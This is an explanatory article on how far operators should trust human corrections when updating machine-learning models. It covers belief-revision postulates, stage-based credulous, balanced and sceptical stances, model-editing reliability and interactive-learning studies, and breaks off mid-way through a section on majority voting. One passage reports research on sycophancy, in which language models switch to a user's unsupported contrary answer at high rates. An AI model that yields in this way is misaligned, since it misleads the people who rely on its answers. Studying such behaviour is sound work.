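# How Far to Trust Human Feedback When Updating a Machine-Learning Model

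## Three ways of weighing a correction against what a model already knows

Many machine-learning systems let the people who build, test or use a model correct it when they think it is wrong, whether by pressing a button, giving a rating or adding a line to a file of examples. Whoever runs the system must then decide how much the correction should count against what the model has already learned. The correction may be right, but it may also be a slip, a matter of taste or an act of sabotage, and a model that absorbs every correction can end up worse than it started. Logicians have studied the general form of this problem since the 1980s under the name of belief revision, the theory of how a body of beliefs should change when new information arrives.

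Suppose a spam filter puts a message from a bank in the junk folder, and someone marks it as genuine. During development, that person is probably the developer, who knows what the filter should do and is correcting it on purpose. Some weeks later, it may be one of twenty testers, and another tester may have marked a nearly identical message as junk. After release, the correction comes from one of millions of accounts, a few of which belong to spammers.

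A spam filter is a classifier, a model that takes a description of a case and returns one label, or class, from a fixed list. The description is a set of features, such as whether the sender is in the address book. Feedback is a correction, rating or rule that a person gives about the model's output and that may be used to change the model. An update is a lasting change to the model or to the record of what it knows. The people who run the system need a stance, which is a policy for how much weight to give new feedback against existing knowledge. Under a credulous stance, they follow the feedback whenever the two conflict. Under a sceptical stance, they keep the existing knowledge and accept feedback only where it fits. Under a balanced stance, neither has priority by default, and either may have to change.

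Logicians use the word "update" more narrowly than engineers do. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) makes the usual distinction between revision, which corrects a description of a world that has stayed the same, and update, which records that the world has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives an example. Someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she learns that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she learns that somebody has since put a book there, she should conclude nothing about the magazine. Most corrections to a classifier are revisions in this sense, as with the bank's message, which was genuine all along.

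### Users' trust, and agreement in conversation

A stance concerns how far a system's operators rely on what others tell them about it. Much research instead studies how far users rely on the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports experiments on whether giving feedback changes people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy. In one condition, participants corrected a text classifier's explanation by clicking on the words that should be highlighted. Making such corrections could lead users to trust a system whichever stance its operators take.

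*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes an online study in which people judged whether their feedback had improved an agent, a program that chooses actions. They tended to assume that feedback always helps. Side-by-side demonstrations that highlighted key differences in the agent's behaviour made their judgements more accurate. An operator who asks people whether their corrections helped may therefore get unreliable answers.

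When a chatbot gives way to a user in conversation, its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, are not updated either. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, call the change of answer "in-context updating", and use "factual sycophancy" only for moving towards a mistaken belief that the user has stated without support. They gave language models factual questions along with an assertion that contradicted the model's own answer and was correct half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also much harder to correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%.

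*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model changes its answer only when the pull of the suggestion outweighs how firmly it held that answer, so the rate of changed answers depends on both. An operator deciding how to treat a correction similarly weighs a new claim against what the model already knows, but chooses the weights deliberately, and the result lasts longer than one conversation.

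### A stance for each stage of a system's life

In *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, Rago and Martinez (2024) proposed that the right way to weigh a correction depends on the stage the system has reached. The paper belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs. Most of the field's methods produce an explanation but don't let the person respond to it. That was still the case when *ReasonX* (2026) introduced a tool that lets users refine an explanation by adding and withdrawing constraints. Rago and Martinez wanted a formal account of what should happen when a person's response contradicts information already in the system.

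In development, they suppose a single user, typically a developer hunting for faults. The stance is credulous, because the purpose of the exercise is to bring the model into line with the feedback. Even the recorded class of a known case should yield, for instance where the model's default settings were unsuitable or the user's preferences have changed. (A change of preferences is a change in the world, so a strict logician would file that example under update. Rago and Martinez treat everything as revision.)

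In evaluation, a group of people, such as experts in the relevant field, refine the model before its release at scale. The model has to take in feedback from several people, and no single person's view should automatically override what the model already knows. This stage therefore calls for the balanced stance, in which the new rule, the old rules or both may change, with as little loss of information as possible.

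After deployment, feedback comes from a large population of users and serves mainly to fill gaps in the system's knowledge. Rago and Martinez give autonomous vehicles as an example. They recommend scepticism towards this feedback because the group is large and because changes to a product already on the market may raise legal issues. If a correction contradicts existing knowledge, the system keeps that knowledge and accepts at most part of the correction.

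Each of these justifications is only a few lines long. The paper is a formal proposal and contains no experiments, so it does not test which of the three stances works best for a classifier. Rago and Martinez's reasons also have less to do with the stage itself than with things that usually accompany it. They recommend balance during evaluation because several people are giving feedback, and scepticism during deployment because very many people are and because deployment raises legal concerns. But a hospital might deploy a classifier that only one specialist ever corrects, in which case the stage and the number of users would suggest different stances. Rago and Martinez may well accept this, since they call their list of settings non-exhaustive. Their scheme also does not take into account whether a particular person has usually been right, which is the basis of its main rival, trust by track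 record.

Rago and Martinez based their stages on a life cycle that Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn by trial and reward. It has four phases: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. During learning, a domain expert trains the agent by rating its actions, giving advice and demonstrating the task. Another gap in the three-stance scheme is that it has no counterpart to this phase, the one most devoted to human feedback. An expert teaching a half-trained model works alone, like the developer, but has expertise like that of the evaluation group, and the scheme does not specify which stance should apply.

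Retzlaff and colleagues also describe the phases as cyclical. After deployment, the developers decide whether the agent should continue learning, keep a fixed policy or retrain because its environment has changed. A system can return from deployment to an earlier phase, and presumably to an earlier stance. Keeping the policy fixed is stricter than any of the three stances, since even a sceptical operator accepts feedback that fits what the model already knows.

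### Writing down what a classifier knows

Rago and Martinez describe the classifier in if-then rules so that they can define exactly when feedback conflicts with existing knowledge. The resulting knowledge base has two parts, data rules and explanation rules. A data rule gives the class of one known case and specifies a value for every feature. An explanation rule describes how the model classifies many cases, and it is tentative because the methods that extract such rules from a classifier can be imprecise. Feedback also comes as rules, one at a time.

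The supplement to their paper gives a small example with three classes and three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The classifier's output is recorded for six of the eight possible cases.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a data rule. Nothing is on record for (0,0,0) or (0,0,1). Two explanation rules complete the knowledge base:

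- if features 1 and 2 are both present, the class is 1;
- if feature 2 or feature 3 is present, the class is not 3.

A rule covers a case when the case meets its "if" part. Two rules conflict when both cover some possible case and no class would satisfy both. A knowledge base is consistent when no two of its rules conflict, and the base above passes this test. But the test can miss a contradiction because it compares rules only in pairs. Three rules that exclude class 1, class 2 and class 3 respectively for the same case would pass, because any two of them leave one class open, even though all three together leave none. This could happen in practice if several testers each excluded a class.

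Consistency is a relation among rules, while coherence relates a rule to the classifier. A rule's score is the share of the known cases it covers for which the classifier's output is a class the rule allows. If the score reaches a chosen threshold between 0 and 1, the rule is coherent with the classifier at that threshold. Both explanation rules score 1, because the rule about features 1 and 2 agrees with the classifier on both known cases it covers, and the rule excluding class 3 agrees on all five it covers. A cruder rule, "if feature 1 is present, the class is 1", covers four known cases and agrees on two, so it scores one half. Rago and Martinez set the threshold at 1 for most of their analysis, but they want to be able to lower it because a useful generalisation may have exceptions.

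The paper proves that if the data rules record every known case correctly, a set of new rules is coherent with the classifier exactly when adding it to the data rules creates no conflict. An operator could therefore check new rules against the data rules without running the classifier again. However, the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the new rules agree with each other. Without it, the result fails on unseen cases. For example, if (0,0,0) is unseen, one rule might put it in class 1 and another in class 2. Both would count as coherent, because a rule that covers no known case passes automatically. Requiring the new rules to be consistent with each other easily fixes this, but the flaw matters because unseen cases are where the scheme is meant to help deployed systems gain from feedback.

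The scheme changes only this logical description, not the classifier itself. If an operator accepts a rule that puts (1,1,1) in class 2, the description changes, but the classifier keeps outputting "class 1" until somebody retrains it. As corrections accumulate, the description drifts away from the model. Rago and Martinez suggest that the distance between the two, measured by coherence or in some other way, could signal that retraining is due, but they do not say how large the distance should be first. The delay matters a good deal to users, since a system may repeat a mistake even after the correction has been added to its description.

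### Three corrections

Three corrections to this small classifier will bring out where the stances differ.

Correction A assigns the case (1,1,1) to class 2. This conflicts with the data rule that assigns the same case to class 1, and with the explanation rule that features 1 and 2 together mean class 1. The correction is consistent with the rule excluding class 3.

Correction B puts the case (0,0,1) in class 3. No data rule covers this case, so B doesn't contradict any known behaviour of the classifier. But B does conflict with the explanation rule about features 2 and 3, which excludes class 3 because feature 3 is present. That rule is a generalisation that nobody has tested on this case.

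Correction C is a general rule that every case without feature 1 is in class 1. Of the four cases it covers, the record puts (0,1,0) in class 1, which matches C, and (0,1,1) in class 2, which contradicts it. The record doesn't classify (0,0,0) or (0,0,1). C conflicts with neither explanation rule.

A and B come from the supplement, but C does not. The general correction that Rago and Martinez use there, "if features 1 and 2 are both present, the class is not 1", is wrong about every known case it covers, so there is little reason to keep any part of it. C is right about half of the known cases it covers and adds something new about two unseen cases, which makes it harder to accept whole or reject. B and C also disagree about (0,0,1). Rago and Martinez assume that each piece of feedback arrives independently, so A, B and C are each weighed separately against the original knowledge base.

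### Five conditions on a revision

Belief revision theorists usually start with postulates, which are conditions that the result of a change should meet, and then look for procedures that meet them. This tradition goes back to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Rago and Martinez considered how well each of five postulates suits the three settings. The five come from the branch of the tradition that works with finite sets of separately held beliefs.

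Success requires that new information always be accepted. For rules, this means that each case the correction covers must also be covered by some rule in the revised base that allows only classes the correction allows. Applied to C, this requires class 1 for all four cases without feature 1, including the one recorded as class 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes success as the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, since a reasoner may find some statements so implausible that nothing could make her believe them. Logicians who drop the postulate call the result non-prioritised revision, which may reject new information or accept only part of it.

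There are several ways to weaken the success requirement. Relative success requires the operator either to accept the whole correction or to leave the base unchanged. Weak success requires the operator to accept any correction that doesn't conflict with the base. Proxy success requires the operator to accept some part of the correction, in the form of a weaker rule that follows from the correction. Weak proxy success doesn't require the weaker rule to follow from the correction, so the operator can reject the correction outright.

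Under inclusion, the only rule that can enter the base is the correction itself. Old rules can be kept or removed, but not modified to fit the correction, because a modified rule counts as a new one. Rago and Martinez find this too rigid for development and evaluation, where they would like explanation rules to adapt, and they sketch replacements. For deployment they settle on weak inclusion, under which no other rule may enter if the correction is added in full.

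Consistency usually requires that the base have no conflicts after the change, even if it had some before. For all three settings, Rago and Martinez prefer a weaker requirement called consistency preservation, under which a base only has to stay consistent if it was consistent before. A person who gives feedback should not have to resolve contradictions that were already there. They also consider applying this requirement only to the data rules, because the explanation rules are so tentative.

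The postulate of relevance prevents needless loss by allowing an old rule to be removed only if it contributes to a conflict with the correction. Correction A has no bearing on (1,0,0), so an operator that accepts A may not delete the data rule for that case. Rago and Martinez list relevance as suitable in its original form for every setting, but this fits badly with their objection to inclusion. Whenever an old rule is removed, the original form also forbids adding anything except the correction, which rules out the trimming they wanted to permit. They notice the difficulty and suggest a weaker postulate called core-retainment, but their summary table keeps the original.

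Uniformity requires that if two corrections conflict with exactly the same parts of the base, the same old rules survive whichever correction arrives. For example, A and the vaguer correction "(1,1,1) is not in class 1" both conflict only with the data rule for (1,1,1) and the explanation rule about features 1 and 2. An operator that deleted the data rule for one correction and kept it for the other would violate uniformity. Rago and Martinez think this regularity could help a company show that it handles feedback as regulators expect.

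The table below gives the scheme as Rago and Martinez summarise it, with the symbols in words.

| | Development | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Credulous | Balanced | Sceptical |
| Users giving feedback | One | A small group | A large population |
| Priority in a conflict | Feedback | Neither by default | Existing knowledge |
| Success | In full | Relative, weak, proxy or weak proxy | Weak, proxy or weak proxy |
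| Inclusion | May need a new version | May need a new version | Weak inclusion |
| Consistency | Preservation | Preservation | Preservation |
| Relevance | In full | In full | In full |
| Uniformity | In full | In full | In full |

The settings differ only on success and inclusion, but that choice affects how easily an operator can find a suitable procedure. *On revising fuzzy belief bases* (2012), which extends the standard result to statements that are true to a degree, shows that an operation satisfies five such postulates in their standard form exactly when it belongs to a well-understood family called partial meet revision. Broadly, these procedures take the largest parts of the old base that are compatible with the new information, select the best of them and keep what the selected parts have in common. An operator who wants all five postulates therefore knows which procedures to use,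 but one who weakens success or inclusion can no longer rely on this result. Rago and Martinez expect the credulous stance to need only small changes to existing procedures of this kind. For the balanced and sceptical stances, they name several candidates from the literature on non-prioritised revision, some of which they may have to combine, and they leave the exact match between postulates and procedures to future work.

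## The credulous stance: the developer's correction wins

While a model is in development, its developer usually knows better than anyone what it is for. The training data for a spam filter shows which messages people marked as junk, but not which mistakes would annoy the company's customers most. When the developer disagrees with the model, the model has most likely learned something wrong, because she is examining it for such faults. She will also have to answer for the model after release, and it would be strange to hold her responsible for behaviour that persisted after she tried to correct it.

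The developer can easily undo her own mistakes at this stage, because she can keep a copy of the earlier model and nobody outside depends on the output yet. A wrong correction may take her an afternoon to undo, while a fault that remains because the system did not apply a right one may reach every user. Credulity can therefore be justified even if developers are often wrong, provided they notice their mistakes while there is still time to undo them.

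*Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, gives a practical reason for acting on corrections at once. It describes machine-learning specialists who were grouping proteins for a team of biochemists. When the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together, the specialists would go away, adjust the algorithm, and bring the new result to another meeting. They found this so slow that they built tools for trying many groupings in one sitting. This way of working, called interactive machine learning, relies on immediate, small updates to one aspect of the model, so that a person can see what each correction did. If the system rejected some corrections, the person could not easily tell whether a correction had been mistaken or had never been applied.

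### How the old rules make room

In symbols, let K be the knowledge base, r the correction and K \* r the base after revision. Write cases(r) for the cases that a rule covers and classes(r) for the classes it allows. The success postulate, as Rago and Martinez adapt it to rules, requires that

for every x in cases(r), there is a rule s in K \* r such that x ∈ cases(s) and classes(s) ⊆ classes(r).

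Adding r unchanged to the base always satisfies this postulate, since s can be r itself. Logicians call a revision that meets the postulate "prioritised" because new information takes priority over old.

The success postulate doesn't limit what else the operator discards. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, discusses an extreme case called full-meet revision. It satisfies all eight standard postulates for revising a set of beliefs that includes all its logical consequences. Yet when the new statement contradicts the old beliefs, only that statement and its logical consequences survive. If a developer corrected the filter about one message, the filter would retain no information about any others.

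Procedures for finite bases can do much less damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual method as removing whatever conflicts with the new information and then adding it. Partial meet revision decides what to remove by looking at the largest parts of the base that are compatible with the correction. Kernel revision instead finds every minimal set of old rules that conflicts with the correction, called a kernel, and removes at least one rule from each.

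Correction A, which puts (1,1,1) in class 2, conflicts separately with one data rule and with the explanation rule about features 1 and 2. Each of these rules therefore forms a kernel by itself and must be removed. The remaining rules are the only maximal subset of the base consistent with A, so partial meet revision gives the same result.

The two procedures agree on any single correction to a base that was consistent beforehand. Rago and Martinez compare rules only in pairs, so all the old rules that individually agree with the correction can stay together, and only one result is possible. More than one result is possible only under a stricter consistency test, which also detects when three rules together exclude every class for a case. If the base holds two of those rules and the developer adds the third, the two old rules form a single kernel. The operator may then remove either or both,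 and the success postulate does not determine which.

Deleting the explanation rule is more than A requires, since A only concerns a case with feature 3. For development, Rago and Martinez propose a looser version of the inclusion postulate, under which the revised base may contain the correction and any rules that the old base already enforced. The operator can then narrow the explanation rule to "if features 1 and 2 are present and feature 3 is absent, the class is 1". The stored class of (1,1,1) changes from 1 to 2, and the rule excluding class 3 does not change. In this example, the narrowed rule adds nothing because it covers only (1,1,0), which already has a data rule. With twenty such features, it would still cover more than 130,000 cases. Correction B, which puts (0,0,1) in class 3, also enters the base, and the operator narrows the rule excluding class 3 to allow it.

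Correction C, which puts every case without feature 1 in class 1, is riskier because success requires the operator to overwrite the known case (0,1,1). The developer may have meant this, or she may have been thinking of the unseen cases (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) and forgotten the exception. Suppose she notices and enters another correction to put (0,1,1) back in class 2. An operator who only deletes rules will remove C because it conflicts with the newer correction. This restores the base to its original state and discards her advice about the unseen cases. An operator who narrows rules would keep C for the other three cases, which is probably what she wanted.

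### From a correction to a changed model

All of this changes only a description of the classifier. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, sort the ways of changing the model itself. In supervised learning, a developer has a dataset D of inputs x with their correct answers y, and a loss function L that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. Training looks for the parameters θ, within a permitted set Θ, that make the total loss smallest:

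θ̂ = argmin<sub>θ ∈ Θ</sub> Σ<sub>(x, y) ∈ D</sub> L(x, y; θ)

A correction can enter through the data, the loss function or the permitted parameters. In one example, a model assesses project proposals, and a public official wants it to favour a proposal more as the proposal's population figure rises. The developer can add or remove examples until the data follow that pattern, or add a penalty to the loss, making it L + λR, where R measures how badly the model violates the request and λ sets the penalty's weight. The developer can also search only among parameters for which the pattern always holds.

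Only the last of these guarantees that the model will follow the correction. One corrected example among thousands may have no visible effect on the retrained model, so a developer who adds a correction to the training data still has to check whether the model follows it. A model trained with a small λ may still violate the request where the data strongly contradict it. In practice, raising λ moves the method from scepticism towards credulity.

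Chen and colleagues also separate feedback about particular cases from feedback about the domain. A radiologist might label one X-ray or point out which region of an X-ray matters. Correction A is about a particular case, and C is about the domain. They are mainly concerned with experts such as doctors and social workers, who rely on a practitioner to turn their feedback into a change to the model. This weakens the case for credulity, because the person who knows what the model is for can no longer see and undo a bad update.

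### Switching off what a model should not use

Rago and Martinez's example of a developer at work is the debugging method that Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni presented in *FIND* (2020). They used convolutional neural networks, a common type of text classifier at the time, which condensed each text into 30 numbers, called hidden features. For each feature, the researchers drew a word cloud of the short phrases that activated it and asked people which class, if any, the cloud suggested. If the answer differed from the class that the model used the feature to support, they fixed the feature's weights at zero and retrained the final layer. This corrects the model through its parameters, and the correction is certain to take effect because the retraining cannot bring the feature back.

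One classifier guessed from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Ten crowd workers judged each feature's word cloud, and the researchers disabled 11.33 features on average based on the majority votes. Measured gender bias fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. A single annotator then disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, even if they also described the job. Bias fell further, but F1, a common accuracy score from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.950 to 0.933.

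Crowd workers' corrections to a classifier for abusive language made its gender bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers' votes left these features active. When one annotator disabled them too, along with every other feature that involved gender, bias fell on three of four measures and barely changed on the fourth. This also lowered F1 by 4% on one dataset and 1% on the other.

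Every one of these corrections formally succeeded, since each disabled feature stayed disabled. The success postulate requires only that the updated model include the correction, but the person making it cares about what the model does afterwards.

FIND comes from an earlier period, and even then Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues warned that inspecting the 768 features of BERT-base, a language model of the time, would take a lot of human effort.

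### Editing single facts in a language model

Later work on language models, known as model editing, has tried to correct one fact at a time without retraining from scratch. Researchers score reliability and locality separately. Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer. Locality is how well the model keeps its answers to unrelated questions, so it plays roughly the same role as the relevance postulate.

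Published model-editing methods had reported reliability of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on ordinary questions that a model had previously answered wrongly, and found an average of 38.5%. The new questions were somewhat harder, but most of the gap came from how earlier researchers had run their tests. They had fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it wrote, so that one wrong word could not lead to another, and had cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model began correctly with "April 1st" but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd", which the older tests would not have counted.

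A developer makes many corrections, so Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 edits in a row. These are their results for Llama-2-7b-chat under realistic testing:

| Method | How it edits | Reliability, single edits | Reliability after 1,000 edits | Locality after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tunes the model | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| MEND | Uses a second network to predict the changes | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
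| ROME | Alters parameters linked to the fact | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | Extends this approach to many facts at once | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | Adds a separate memory | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |
| WISE | Adds a separate memory | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |

FT-M kept about half of the corrections but ruined almost all of the model's unrelated knowledge, while GRACE preserved that knowledge but learned almost none of the corrections. A developer who checked only whether the corrections worked would choose FT-M and might not notice the damage. Later corrections also damaged earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to another model in five batches, the first batch worked well initially but deteriorated sharply as they added the others.

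An operator can list the old rules that a correction affects in a rule base, but not in a neural network. Yang and colleagues tested models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are now small and old, so their percentages may not hold for current models. They also did not test methods that give the model the corrected fact as text, which may do better on such questions.

### Corrections that make a model worse

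Credulity can do harm when a model has seen little data. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, gave 43 students an email program that had learned from 50 messages how to sort mail into five folders. The students could change a message's folder and could add, delete or reweight the keywords behind the program's choices. The researchers had usable logs for 30 students, and compared the resulting classifiers with ones trained on the folder choices of the emails' original owners. The students' corrections raised accuracy in 60% of cases, but changes ranged from a gain of 54 percentage points to a loss of 46. Changing one keyword could move most of the inbox to a different folder. The program marked moved messages in red, and 12 students complained about what the researchers called the "wall of red".

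The students' corrections were only part of the cause. When the researchers gave one classifier extra messages with the owners' labels, its accuracy still swung wildly until it had about 70 examples. After the 51st example, it recognised almost no messages from one folder. With so few examples, any single one can drastically change a model, whether or not its label is right. The program had an undo button, and students were more likely to press it when a change had moved many messages to the wrong folder. This supports the argument that mistakes are easy to undo in development, at least when they are large and visible. Ignoring corrections was a problem too, since 16 students complained that the program learned too little from them.

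Small damage that goes unnoticed is a greater threat to the credulous stance. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with machine-learning experience to improve a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. For each of 56 words, the participants saw how the model would score on 100 development reviews with and without the word, then decided whether the model should use it. In doing so, they fitted the model to those 100 reviews. Average F1 on them rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 separate reviews it fell, though by too little to rule out chance.

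Wu and colleagues also simulated such decisions with other datasets, algorithms and amounts of training data, and again found no significant improvement on unseen reviews. They limit their conclusion to choosing words for this kind of task. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues got better results by removing features, and they think it helps to show people the whole model instead of individual predictions. Another likely reason is that the people in their study knew something that was not in the training data, such as that gender should not decide who counts as a surgeon. In the film study, by contrast, the training and test reviews came from the same collection, and an algorithm can learn from the data that "awful" is a useful word.

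Credulity also goes wrong when the person has already seen the model's estimate, because the system can then count the same data twice. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data. Suppose a system shows a user that a keyword has a 0.8 probability of being relevant, and she answers 0.9. If the system treats her answer as independent evidence, it multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 9 to 1 and gets 36 to 1, a probability of 0.97, higher than either estimate. Daee and colleagues assume instead that she has already combined the system's estimate with her own knowledge as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Her own contribution is then 9 divided by 4, or odds of 2.25 to 1. If she had repeated 0.8, her contribution would have been 1 to 1, and the system's estimate would have stayed the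 same.

They tested this with people who judged which keywords help to predict the star ratings of kitchen products. Without feedback, the model's mean squared error was 1.835. Among the 22 participants who saw the machine's estimates, taking their answers at face value reduced the error to 1.744. Dividing out the machine's share reduced it to 1.705 and improved the result for every participant. The credulous method therefore helped, but it missed about three tenths of the possible gain. This problem arises when corrections carry weights, but not in a rule base, where adding the same rule twice has no effect.

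A system can also accept feedback but misinterpret it. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people taught a simulated agent to bake a cake by rewarding its actions. Although the instructions did not allow them to tell the agent what to do next, some people rewarded objects they wanted it to use, such as an empty bowl within its reach. A system that treated these rewards as praise for past actions would have reinforced actions that people had not meant to praise. When the researchers redesigned the agent to treat such rewards as guidance, it learned significantly better.

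### Testing on data the developer has not seen

A defender of the credulous stance can reply that the developer should accept the correction, test the new model on held-out data (examples kept out of training) and undo the change if the score falls. Wu and colleagues could detect the overfitting in their study because they had split the reviews into three sets. The model learned from the training set, participants saw scores on the development set, and nobody looked at the test set until the end.

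The reply works only while the developer does not look at the test set. As Daee and colleagues note, a validation set becomes another training set once the user starts reacting to the results. If a developer checks the test set after every correction and keeps only the changes that help, she will gradually fit the model to that set as well. The rapid cycle of correcting and checking that makes interactive learning attractive therefore makes the test set less reliable for detecting mistaken corrections. She can put off the problem by collecting new test data, but that takes time and money.

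A single overall score will also miss some kinds of harm. Yang and colleagues used a separate test to detect the loss of unrelated knowledge in edited language models, and the rise in gender bias after the crowd's corrections also needed its own measure.

Held-out data can count against a good correction. If the developer enters correction A because the classifier's purpose has changed, test examples like (1,1,1) will still have the old class. Unless she relabels them, the corrected model will score lower for doing what she asked.

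The test data may also share the faults of the training data. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist posts in a newsgroup collection. It learned to recognise atheist posts partly by names, such as Keith and Schneider, that happened to occur often in them. The researchers then disabled about half of the features on the basis of crowd workers' votes. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts from the same collection, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on a separate set of web pages about religion, where those names were no help. A developer who tested only on the held-out posts would have undone the corrections.

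## The balanced stance: testers and model each give way

A developer's test data can omit the same things she overlooks, which is a good reason to let other people correct the model before its release. Suppose a fraud investigator, a customer-service manager and a nurse test the spam filter. The investigator knows how criminals imitate banks, the manager knows which mistakes make customers complain, and the nurse knows that a message full of drug names may well come from a pharmacy. The training data may contain none of this. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that input from diverse people reduces the chance of overlooking something important.

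The three testers share one model, and they will also contradict each other. If the operator follows every correction, the manager's advice on Tuesday can undo the investigator's from Monday, and the released model depends on who spoke last. If the operator always trusts the model over the testers, their feedback has no effect. The balanced stance is meant to avoid both outcomes.

### Accepting part of a correction

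The weakened forms of success limit how far an operator may go in refusing a correction. Full success requires the revised base K \* r to enforce r, which means that every case r covers must fall under some rule in the base that is at least as strict as r. Rago and Martinez formulate the weaker versions as follows.

| Postulate | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relative success | K \* r contains r, or K \* r = K | The operator adds all of correction C and overwrites the known case (0,1,1), or ignores C |
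| Weak success | If r conflicts with nothing in K, then K \* r enforces r | "(0,0,0) is in class 2" conflicts with no rule, so the operator must accept it |
| Proxy success | For some rule r′ that r enforces, K \* r enforces r′ and K \* r = K \* r′ | The operator accepts C for every case except (0,1,1) |
| Weak proxy success | For some rule r′, K \* r enforces r′ and K \* r = K \* r′ | The operator refuses correction A and keeps (1,1,1) in class 1 |

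The equation K \* r = K \* r′ means the operator would have produced the same base if the tester had offered r′ instead of r.

Proxy success is a weaker requirement than it seems, because an operator can satisfy it without learning anything. Correction A puts (1,1,1) in class 2, which implies that (1,1,1) is not in class 3. The base already enforces this, so an operator could refuse A, name "not class 3" as the accepted part, and still comply with the postulate. A tester who is told that part of her correction was accepted should ask which part.

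The standard procedure for partial acceptance comes from Fermé and Hansson (1999), in *Selective revision*. A function f first reduces the correction to its credible part, and an ordinary revision then accepts that part in full:

K ∘ r = K \* f(r)

Garapa (2022) repeats their example of a parent whose small daughter says that a dinosaur has broken her grandmother's vase. The parent will probably believe that the vase is broken, but not that a dinosaur broke it. Operators usually want f(r) to follow from r, so that f can weaken a correction but not add to it. They may also want f to leave a correction unchanged when it conflicts with nothing.

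In *Choosing What to Believe*, Resina, Garapa and colleagues (2020) extended the procedure to finite bases of logical sentences. They proved that an operation meets proxy success and six other conditions exactly when it combines a suitable f with partial meet revision. This supplies only some of the theory that Rago and Martinez left for later. The six conditions include versions of relevance and uniformity that apply only when the operator accepts an entire correction, whereas Rago and Martinez's scheme requires both postulates in full.

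None of these results determines which f an operator should use. The parent in the example relies on knowing that dinosaurs are extinct. With several testers, f could depend on who is speaking. *Who's the Expert?*, a 2022 paper on belief change with several sources, studies operators that weaken each report to a part consistent with its source's expertise. Under such an operator, the nurse's rule about messages with drug names might count for medical mail but not for advertisements. The credible part can also depend on the state of the world. Aravanis and Koutras describe a robot that is told to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, the robot can still carry out half of the instruction.

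### Testers against the record

Rago and Martinez suggest that during evaluation an operator might protect the data rules and let only the explanation rules change, for example if someone has curated the dataset to remove bias. The operator must then refuse A, because it contradicts the data rule for (1,1,1).

Correction B, which puts the unseen case (0,0,1) in class 3, contradicts only the explanation rule that excludes class 3 whenever feature 2 or feature 3 is present. The operator accepts B and narrows that rule to "if feature 2 is present, or features 1 and 3 are both present, the class is not 3". The narrowed rule still covers the same five known cases but no longer covers the one unseen case, which the tester disputed. The operator adds correction C, which puts every case without feature 1 in class 1, to the base for all of those cases except (0,1,1).

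B does as well under the balanced stance as under the credulous one, but A wins only under the credulous stance. An operator who protects the data rules is credulous about unseen cases but sceptical about known ones.

That policy is strange if nobody has checked the record. In this example, the data rules record the classifier's output, which may have been wrong. If (1,1,1) belongs in class 2, then A is a correction that testing should bring in, but the protection keeps it out. Rago and Martinez also mention a looser arrangement that protects every data rule except those explicitly mentioned in the feedback, which would mean the operator could accept A.

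The operator also has to deal with testers who contradict each other. B and C disagree about (0,0,1), but it doesn't matter which arrives first. B becomes a protected data rule, and the operator narrows C, the general rule, so that it no longer conflicts with B. Order does matter if another tester says specifically that (0,0,1) is in class 1, because whichever of B and this new statement arrives first becomes a data rule and blocks the other. Rago and Martinez leave feedback from several users to future work, so an operator with a group of testers has to combine their views before revising the base.

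### Counting votes

The simplest method is to ask several testers about the same case and take the most common answer. Suppose five testers choose between two classes, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

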